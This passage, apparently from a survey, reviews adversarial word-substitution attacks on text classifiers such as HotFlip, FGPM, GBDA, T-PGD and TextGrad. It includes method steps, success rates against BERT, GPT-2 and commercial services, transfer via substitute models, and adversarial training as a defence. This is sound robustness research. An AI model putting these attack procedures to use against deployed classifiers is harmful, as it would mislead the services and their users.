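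The trigger experiment of Arockiaraj and colleagues fits less well. Random sampling did nearly as well as the gradient even though the attack could use any word, probably because so many words worked. Screening the whole vocabulary should therefore help most when the list of candidate words is long and effective words are rare. A direct test would vary the length of the list and compare HotFlip's score with exact tests at each length. Yoo and colleagues varied the candidates but used gradients only for ranking.

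The black-box attacks' lead may be partly due to weak gradient attacks in these comparisons, which choose a word by sign matching or by an estimate they don't check. A better attack would use the estimate to make a shortlist and test only those words, as Wallace and colleagues did with 20 words per position. In the 71-word review, testing the five candidates with the best estimates, out of 50, for each of nine changes would take 45 exact tests and about ten gradients, still far less work than 522 queries. An attacker with the parameters can also run every black-box attack. The comparisons therefore show only that these particular attacks made poor use of white-box access, not that such access is useless.

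### Cheaper texts and substitute classifiers

The strongest argument for using gradients is that they reduce the computation needed per text, which matters most in adversarial training. To produce one attacked version of each of 25,000 training reviews, a query-only attack would need about 13 million queries, at 522 per review, while HotFlip would need 250,000 forward and 250,000 backward passes. The developer would have to repeat the attacks as the classifier changed.

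Measured times confirm the advantage, though the gap is smaller on short texts. Xu and colleagues recorded the seconds per text:

| Attack | Film sentences | Yelp, 34 words on average | Yelp, 82 words on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

Many of TextFooler's queries can run in parallel because the deletions don't depend on each other. That may be why TextFooler took only about three times as long as HotFlip on the shorter Yelp reviews. Its sentence encoder also takes time, so the queries account for only part of the difference.

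Each query to a commercial service also has to cross a network. TextBugger's black-box version took 5 to 134 seconds per IMDB review on the online services, while Li and colleagues say the white-box version could produce hundreds of texts a second. An attacker can't compute gradients on a remote service, but can attack a substitute classifier and submit only the finished text.

Li and colleagues tried this with texts made to fool their own convolutional network and LSTM. The table compares the IMDB results with those from querying the services directly, and also lists each service's error rate on ordinary reviews.

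| Target | Ordinary error rate | Texts from the CNN | Texts from the LSTM | Direct queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14.7% | 20.4% | 27.4% | 70.1% |
| IBM Watson | 10.4% | 21.2% | 27.3% | 97.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 10.4% | 31.4% | 26.7% | 100% |
| Amazon AWS | 24.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 100% |

Attacks that queried the service directly succeeded at least two and a half times as often as transferred texts. The transferred texts may have fooled the services less often than the table suggests, because Li and colleagues don't say whether they left out reviews that a service already mislabelled. On Amazon's service, one transfer rate is below the ordinary error rate and the other is less than half a percentage point above it. Also, many of the edits were misspellings, so these figures are weak evidence about how word substitutions transfer.

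Attacks that change very little seem to transfer worst. Xu and colleagues tested BERT on texts that had fooled their recurrent and convolutional classifiers. TextFooler's texts fooled BERT least often, while those from Tsai and colleagues' attack, which rounds perturbed vectors and alters much more of the text, fooled it most often. Xu and colleagues found that TextFooler tends to stop just past the decision boundary, where the two labels have nearly equal scores. Another classifier's boundary will be in a slightly different place, so a text that barely crosses one may not cross the other.

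Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern. PWWS texts transferred slightly worse than those of other attacks when PWWS changed only 3.8% of the words, but better when every attack changed 10%. An attacker with a substitute model could therefore keep editing after the label changes, and with a gradient, choosing each extra swap takes little computation. The extra swaps make the text differ more from the original.

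### Readability and preserved meaning

An attack that queries the classifier can measure a swap's effect on the output exactly and still choose a swap that changes what the text means to a reader. Yang and colleagues' Greedy Attack turned "a fantastic cast" into "a unconvincing cast" to make a positive review look negative. PWWS replaced the rating "1/10" with "7" in a negative review, because it treats such a rating as a named entity and replaces it with the most common entity of the same type in texts of other classes, here a number from positive reviews. The rest of that review still complains about the film, but the edit reverses its clearest judgement.

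Xu and colleagues scored the texts automatically before showing any to people. They measured the similarity in meaning to the original, where higher is better, and acceptability, a fluency score based on language-model probabilities, where less negative is better. These are the scores for short Yelp reviews and a BiLSTM with attention, at the stronger attack setting:

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | BLEU | Meaning | Acceptability |
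|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, rounded | 72.7% | 2.7 | −33.6 | −34.5 |
| Tsai and colleagues | 75.3% | 41.2 | −7.6 | −20.7 |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 | −7.8 |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 | −2.9 |

HotFlip's BLEU is close to TextFooler's, but its meaning score is less than half as high. BLEU penalises changing "good" to "awful" no more than changing it to "fine". Acceptability doesn't measure similarity to the original text. Against a BiLSTM without attention, rounded DeepFool got the best acceptability score of all the attacks, 0.5, with a BLEU of 2.9, so its texts apparently resembled ordinary English but had almost nothing in common with the originals.

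TextFooler's lead in this table may reflect its limits on substitutions, so it doesn't show that exact tests produce better texts than gradients. TextFooler accepts only synonyms that pass its similarity checks, whereas HotFlip, as Xu and colleagues describe it, makes the swap with the largest estimated rise in loss. Running HotFlip's score on TextFooler's candidates would have separated the effect of these limits from the effect of the scoring method.

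For the human ratings, Xu and colleagues chose HotFlip, TextFooler and the attack of Tsai and colleagues, each at a mild and a strong setting. They took 50 texts per attack and setting, half originally positive and half negative. Crowdworkers who had passed a quiz judged whether each text was a good paraphrase of the original, how natural it read, and whether its sentiment was positive or negative.

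On the short Yelp reviews, only TextFooler produced acceptable paraphrases. HotFlip's texts read almost as naturally as the originals at the mild setting but less so at the strong one. TextFooler's texts seemed slightly more natural than the originals at the strong setting, but this difference is probably chance, because with 50 texts a percentage can easily be off by ten points or more.

HotFlip and TextFooler also preserved the sentiment better than the attack of Tsai and colleagues, but Xu and colleagues conclude that all the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment, especially on short reviews that express a clear opinion. However, for HotFlip and TextFooler, readers agreed with the original label more often at the strong setting than at the mild one, whereas more reversals should have lowered agreement. A small sample could also explain this result.

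## Since 2019: gradients over synonym sets and word probabilities

Most of the gradient attacks in those comparisons either chose a word by a crude score or moved a vector and rounded it to the nearest word. After 2019, researchers tried two other ways of getting from a gradient to a real word. One was to list a word's synonyms first and use the gradient only to choose among them. The other was to optimise numbers that represent the choice of word, such as a probability for each word in each position. Unlike words, these numbers can change by small amounts.

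### One gradient and a short list of synonyms

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, kept to synonyms. Their attack, FGPM, works like this:

1. For every word in the original text, list the words whose vectors lie within a distance of 0.5. The vectors are GloVe vectors after counter-fitting, an adjustment that pushes antonyms apart.
2. Compute the loss gradient at every word with one backward pass.
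3. Score every synonym at every position, and make the swap with the highest score.
4. Stop if the label is wrong and less than a quarter of the words have changed. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

The score for replacing word i is HotFlip's swap score:

(e_new − e_old) · g_i

Wang and colleagues describe a swap's score as the length of the gradient multiplied by the distance the swap moves the word's vector in the gradient's direction, which equals a dot product. The "projection" in the attack's name refers to this distance, not to turning a perturbed vector back into a word.

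The attack differs from HotFlip in its candidate set. It builds each word's synonym list once, from the original text, so a second change at the same position must still use a synonym of the original word, not a synonym of its replacement.

Wang and colleagues tested FGPM on a copy of Kim's convolutional network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, using 200 texts from each of three topic datasets. They compared it with Papernot and colleagues' sign-matching rule, restricted to synonyms, and with three attacks that only query the classifier, including a genetic algorithm, which breeds and tests a population of edited texts. The table gives accuracy under attack for the convolutional network and the LSTM.

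| Attack | AG's News, CNN | AG's News, LSTM | DBPedia, CNN | DBPedia, LSTM | Yahoo, CNN | Yahoo, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 71.5% | 72.5% |
| Sign matching | 72.0% | 61.5% | 80.5% | 77.0% | 38.0% | 43.0% |
| Exact greedy search | 45.5% | 35.0% | 52.0% | 49.0% | 21.5% | 19.5% |
| PWWS | 37.5% | 30.0% | 55.5% | 52.5% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 30.0% | 26.5% | 36.5% | 38.5% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
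| FGPM | 37.5% | 31.0% | 40.0% | 45.5% | 6.0% | 17.0% |

FGPM fooled these networks on 54% to 92% of the texts they had classified correctly, while HotFlip's word-level test on Kim's network had a success rate of 2%. Both attacks use the same score, so the score doesn't explain HotFlip's low rate. FGPM could change up to a quarter of the words instead of one or two, and it chose from different candidates. The tasks also differed, and a news item keeps its topic after substitutions that would reverse the sentiment of a film review.

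Sign matching left accuracy 26 to 40 points higher than FGPM did, and both attacks use gradients to choose among synonyms. This is better evidence against the 2016 rule than the *OpenAttack* comparison, where the two attacks also used different candidates. FGPM's better choice of positions may account for part of the gap.

FGPM's win over exact greedy search in every comparison is more surprising, because Ren and colleagues and Lei and colleagues had both found that exact tests do better than a gradient estimate. The most likely explanation is that the two attacks used different candidate sets, since Wang and colleagues don't say that they shared one. The genetic algorithm, which also relies on exact tests, is a fairer comparison because FGPM adopts its distance limit for synonyms. It beat FGPM every time, though only by 2 to 12 points.

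### Speed, and attacks during training

FGPM was much faster than any of the other attacks. The last column of this table shows how long it would take, at the measured speed, to attack each of the 120,000 AG's News training texts once.

| Attack | 200 texts, CNN | 200 texts, LSTM | Whole training set, LSTM (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGPM | 8 s | 29 s | 4.8 hours |
| Exact greedy search | 276 s | 643 s | 4.5 days |
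| Sign matching | 74 s | 1,676 s | 12 days |
| PWWS | 122 s | 28,203 s | 196 days |
| Genetic algorithm | 965 s | 47,142 s | 327 days |

Some of these differences must come from the implementations rather than the methods. PWWS needs far fewer queries than exact greedy search and was faster on the convolutional network, but it took 44 times as long on the LSTM. Exact greedy search was the fastest attack without gradients overall, and FGPM was 12 to 77 times as fast across the nine tests.

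Wang and colleagues used this speed for adversarial training. Earlier researchers had attacked a finished classifier and retrained it on the results, with modest gains. Wang and colleagues instead ran FGPM throughout training, against the classifier's current parameters. At the speed they measured on an LSTM, one pass through the 1.4 million Yahoo texts would take about 16 days, so their training program was presumably faster than the one they timed, perhaps because it attacked many texts at once.

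Their training method minimises

½ J(x) + ½ J(x_adv) + ½ ‖F(x) − F(x_adv)‖

where x_adv is the attacked version of the text x and F gives the class scores. The last term, called logit pairing, penalises the classifier for scoring the two texts differently. These are the results on AG's News, with accuracy on unaltered texts measured on the full test set:

| Classifier | Attack | Ordinary training | With FGPM texts | With FGPM texts and logit pairing |
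|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | None | 92.3% | 92.3% | 91.8% |
| CNN | FGPM | 37.5% | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| CNN | Genetic algorithm | 30.0% | 75.0% | 88.0% |
| LSTM | None | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.0% |
| LSTM | FGPM | 31.0% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| LSTM | Genetic algorithm | 26.5% | 83.0% | 88.0% |

Most of the gain comes from the attacked texts, and ordinary accuracy falls by less than a point. The protection also extends to attacks not used in training, including the genetic algorithm. Uninformative gradients alone can make a gradient attack fail, but they can't explain the protection against the genetic algorithm, which doesn't use gradients.

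Logit pairing could still make the classifier look safer than it is. It reduces the differences in class scores that guide the query-based attacks, so they might miss combinations of substitutions that would fool the classifier. An exhaustive search like the one Huang and colleagues ran on short texts would have shown whether the attacks missed any.

### From words to probabilities

FGPM still relies on the first-order estimate for a jump between two words. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) avoided the jump in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* by optimising a probability for every word in every position. They designed their attack, GBDA, for transformers, a family of networks that includes BERT and GPT-2. Transformers read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and relate them to each other through attention instead of a recurrent state. None of the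 results for GBDA or the two attacks after it concern recurrent or convolutional classifiers, though GBDA needs only a classifier that takes word vectors as input.

GBDA works in five steps:

1. Give every token in the vocabulary a score Θ at each position, which the softmax turns into a probability. The original token starts at 12 or 15 and all others at 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000, this gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%.
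2. Draw a random mixture of tokens for each position, using a method called Gumbel-softmax.
3. Give the classifier the average of the token vectors, weighted by the mixture.
4. Compute a loss and its gradient with respect to Θ, and adjust Θ. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a hundred times, with ten mixtures each time.
5. Draw real texts from the final probabilities, up to 100 of them, until one fools the classifier.

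The loss has three parts:

max(φ_y − φ_other + κ, 0) + λ_lm · (improbability under a language model) + λ_sim · (1 − similarity)

Here φ_y is the score of the correct class and φ_other is the highest score of any other class. The first part falls to zero once the wrong class leads by κ, leaving only the penalties to minimize. The second part penalizes low fluency, and the third penalizes differences from the original text as measured by BERTScore, which compares vectors that depend on each token's context. Both penalties accept mixtures as input and have gradients, so the attack can optimize for meaning and fluency at every update instead of filtering candidates beforehand.

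### A worked example of Gumbel-softmax

Suppose the toy review's scores are 2 for "good", 1 for "fine" and 0 for "awful". The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Drawing one word at random would produce a real text but no useful derivative, because a tiny change in a score almost never changes which word is drawn.

Gumbel-softmax separates the randomness from the scores. For each word, it draws a number u between 0 and 1 and computes the noise −ln(−ln u). If u is 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 for the three words, the noise is −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, and the noisy scores are 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37. "Fine" now has the highest score. Over many draws, each word would come out on top exactly as often as its softmax probability says. Instead of picking the winner outright, the method applies another softmax to the noisy scores:

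p_j = exp((Θ_j + noise_j)/T) / Σ_k exp((Θ_k + noise_k)/T)

The temperature T controls how close the result is to a single word. The last column uses the logistic regression from the earlier examples, which gave the original review a 0.9 probability of being positive.

| T | good | fine | awful | Mixed vector | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.07 | (0.69, 0.91) | 0.26 |
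| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 | (0.81, 0.92) | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000 | (0.80, 0.90) | 0.50 |

At T = 1 the classifier confidently labels the mixture negative, but the real word "fine" only brings the review to the decision boundary. The small share of "awful" in the mixture causes this difference because its vector is far from the others. A low temperature closes the gap but makes the derivatives close to zero for most draws. The Gumbel Attack of Yang and colleagues takes its name from the same technique.

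For a given draw, the chain rule gives the derivative of the loss with respect to a word's score:

∂loss/∂Θ_j = (p_j / T) · g · (e_j − e_mix)

where g is the gradient at the mixed vector e_mix. This is the first-order estimate once more, with the mixture in place of the old word. GBDA multiplies it by the word's current share and recomputes it at every small step, so it never has to trust one estimate over a whole jump.

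The formula also shows how much depends on the similarity penalty. Suppose the penalty's value, before weighting by λ_sim, is 0 for "good", 0.02 for "fine" and 0.5 for "awful", and that a mixture's penalty is the weighted average. For the draw at T = 1, leaving out the fluency penalty, the derivatives are:

| λ_sim | good | fine | awful | Score that rises most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 0.64 | −1.65 | awful |
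| 20 | 0.70 | 0.29 | −0.99 | awful |
| 100 | −0.51 | −1.14 | 1.65 | fine |

GBDA lowers the loss, so a score rises when its derivative is negative. Without a strong penalty, the attack moves toward "awful", as HotFlip does without restrictions. Guo and colleagues chose λ_sim from a range of 20 to 200 by testing on separate data. The penalty may help less in a real text than in this example, because BERTScore may rate opposites as similar.

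### What GBDA achieved

On 1,000 AG's News items, GBDA lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. On IMDB reviews, it lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 93.8% to 7.6%. An automatic similarity score stayed at or above 0.8 in nearly all the tests, but the attack could still change a text's meaning. In a news item about Turkey's talks with the European Commission, it changed "Commission" to "Union" and "Turkey" to "Barcelona", and the classifier moved the item from world news to business. The new label is wrong because the item still isn't about business, but the text no longer reports the same event.

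In another example, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence about pesticide limits contradicted another. The attack changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value". This removes the negation that made the second sentence a contradiction, so the original label may no longer be right.

The search takes about 20 seconds per text, which Guo and colleagues report is similar to the time for BERT-Attack, a query-only attack that takes its replacements from BERT's predictions. The search also needs a score for every vocabulary token at every position in the text. A 71-token review with a vocabulary of 30,000 therefore has more than two million of these variables, most of them for tokens that would make no sense in that position.

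The probabilities can also be used to attack classifiers whose parameters are secret. The attacker optimises them on one network, then draws texts from them until one fools the target classifier, which only has to return labels. With probabilities optimised on GPT-2, this lowered BERT's accuracy on AG's News to 8.8% after an average of 107 queries. Transferred texts had worked poorly against commercial services in 2018, but the attacker then submitted a finished text, while this attack draws up to 1,000 variants.

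### Returning to real words during the search

GBDA gives the classifier only mixtures until the last step, so the result can still fail when real words replace them. Two later attacks switch to real words before the last step. In *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) move the word vectors in small steps and decode them into text after each one. In *TextGrad*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) optimise probabilities but draw real texts from them before computing each gradient.

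| Attack | What it optimises | What the network reads when it computes the gradient | When real words return |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGPM | The choice of synonym | Real text | After every swap |
| GBDA | A score for every token | Mixtures of token vectors | After the last update |
| T-PGD (Yuan and colleagues) | Shifts of the word vectors | Shifted vectors | After every step, but the next step starts from the shifted vectors |
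| TextGrad | Probabilities for positions and candidates | Real texts drawn at random | Before every gradient |

T-PGD takes its gradients from the attacker's own BERT classifier and needs only labels from the target. It uses the gradients to shift the word vectors. To turn the shifted vectors back into words, it passes them through some of BERT's layers and then through the part of BERT that fills in missing words during pretraining. Unlike rounding to the nearest word vector, this decoding takes the surrounding words into account. If the decoded text fails to fool the target, the search continues from the shifted vectors rather than from the vectors of the decoded words.

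In the toy example, FGSM had to move "good" by more than 0.083 before the nearest word changed to "fine". An attack that took steps of 0.02 and rounded to the nearest word after each one would return to "good" every time. If it kept the shifted vector and computed a new gradient for each step, it would reach "fine" on the fifth step.

Against BERT on film-review sentences, T-PGD had a success rate of 97.0%. Random shifts of a similar size succeeded 47.5% of the time, so about half of the successes may not need a gradient. Removing the penalty that keeps the decoded text close to the original increased T-PGD's success rate to 100%, but the edits then raised the texts' perplexity by 876 instead of 344. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how well the attack transfers to classifiers that are not pretrained, such as the LSTMs and convolutional networks in the earlier experiments.

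TextGrad uses one set of probabilities to choose which positions to edit and another to choose the replacement words. Suppose "good" has a 0.6 probability of being edited, with probabilities of 0.7 for "fine" and 0.3 for "decent". Of the texts drawn, 40% keep "good", 42% contain "fine" and 18% contain "decent". GBDA would blend these words into one vector, whereas TextGrad runs the classifier on 20 separate texts made of actual words. It then averages the gradients, adjusts the probabilities and pushes them back into their permitted range. After doing this 20 times, it draws 20 final texts and keeps the most fluent one that the classifier misclassifies. If there is none, it restarts from different initial values, up to ten times.

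### A comparison with the same candidates

Hou and colleagues also compared TextGrad, HotFlip and a greedy query-based search using the same source of candidates, which the comparisons with TextFooler had not done. A language model supplied up to 50 candidates per position, and TextGrad's list also went through an antonym filter. MNLI and QNLI are tasks about the relation between two sentences. These are the success rates against BERT.

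| Search | Film sentences | AG's News | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 56.1% | 49.3% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Greedy, exact tests | 87.8% | 60.4% | 88.2% | 68.0% |
| TextGrad, no restarts or sampling | 78.3% | 54.2% | 85.4% | 55.1% |
| TextGrad, no restarts | 90.3% | 68.9% | 91.9% | 65.3% |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 74.5% | 94.1% | 70.5% |

HotFlip's score did clearly worse than exact tests on every task. The gap was much wider for RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT: HotFlip fooled it on 23% of the film sentences, while greedy search fooled it on 91%. These results support the idea that a first-order estimate is a poor way to choose from a short list, at least for transformers.

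But TextGrad also used gradients and beat greedy search on all four tasks, so the gradient itself was evidently not the problem. Its restarts account for part of the lead, and without them it did worse than greedy search on QNLI. Removing the sampling as well lowered its results by another 6 to 15 points and left it behind greedy search on every task. Testing real texts during the search therefore seems to matter a great deal, as the projection problem would suggest.

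One TextGrad run needs 400 forward and 400 backward passes. It averaged 3.65 seconds per text, compared with 1.03 for TextFooler and 11.44 for GBDA. FGPM was faster than query-based attacks because it used one gradient per swap, and TextGrad gives up that speed for a higher success rate.

Many of the successful attacks are also doubtful. Hou and colleagues asked four people to label film sentences that had fooled BERT. The four gave the original label to only 43.5% of TextGrad's texts, and to 39.75% of those from BAE, a query-based attack. With two possible labels, readers usually thought the sentiment had reversed, in which case the classifier's new answer was correct. In a similar test by Yuan and colleagues, three judges gave the original label to 68% of T-PGD's texts, 48% of BERT-Attack's and 92% of the unaltered sentences. Both TextGrad and T-PGD filter out antonyms with WordNet, but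 a new word can reverse the sentiment without being a dictionary antonym. A fluency penalty doesn't prevent this, because "an awful film" is as fluent as "a good film".

The doubtful labels may also explain a difference in adversarial training. When Hou and colleagues trained BERT with TextGrad's attacks, its accuracy under that attack rose from 6.0% to 50.6%, but its accuracy on ordinary film sentences fell from 93.1% to 80.4%. With FGPM's training, the LSTM and the convolutional network lost less than a point on ordinary text. If more than half of the attacked sentences really had changed sentiment, BERT would have learned many wrong answers from their old labels. A text's topic is harder to change by accident. This explanation is a guess, because the classifiers, tasks and attacks also differ.

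Perturbing word vectors during training, as Miyato and colleagues had done, protected classifiers less well than training on real word swaps. BERT trained with one such method had an accuracy of 92.3% on ordinary text, but TextGrad's attack reduced it to 10.2%.

Findings about training methods don't carry over easily from one setting to another. TRADES, a method from image classification, balances ordinary accuracy against robustness. It didn't help in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, where a convolutional network classified 29% of texts correctly under the genetic attack with TRADES and 30% with ordinary training. But when Hou and colleagues combined it with TextGrad on BERT, it gave the best average accuracy under attack of all the methods they tried.

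### Work of 2025 and 2026

All these figures date from 2020 to 2023, so they reflect how well the methods worked against the classifiers of that time. Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) considered many of the gradient attacks inherited from computer vision not effective enough on text, and built an attack based on random sampling instead.

Later work on text classifiers makes more limited use of the gradient. *Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) attacks a BERT classifier of sentiment in tweets. It uses gradients to rank the words, then replaces them with synonyms, as TextFooler does, until the label changes or the classifier loses confidence. Lei and colleagues had proposed a similar division of labour for convolutional networks and LSTMs in 2019. The BERT attack deals with slang and misspellings before it looks for synonyms, and it targets only negative tweets.

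Other recent attacks don't use the gradient. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) ranks words by deleting them and picks replacements from each word's ten nearest neighbours. It mentions A2T, an earlier attack that ranks words by gradient, as related work. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla text, cites HotFlip as background, and its own word-swap attacks also rank words and then substitute them.

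Defenders also use gradients. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses them to help a language model detect texts altered by an attack. Researchers have also used HotFlip's score to search for prompts that make large language models misbehave.

The newer gradient attacks, including GBDA, TextGrad, T-PGD and the attack on tweets, target transformers. FGPM is the last attack described here whose main results concern LSTMs and convolutional networks. These few papers can't establish that the older networks now serve only as baselines, especially in research on defences, where *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) shows that word substitution is still a concern.
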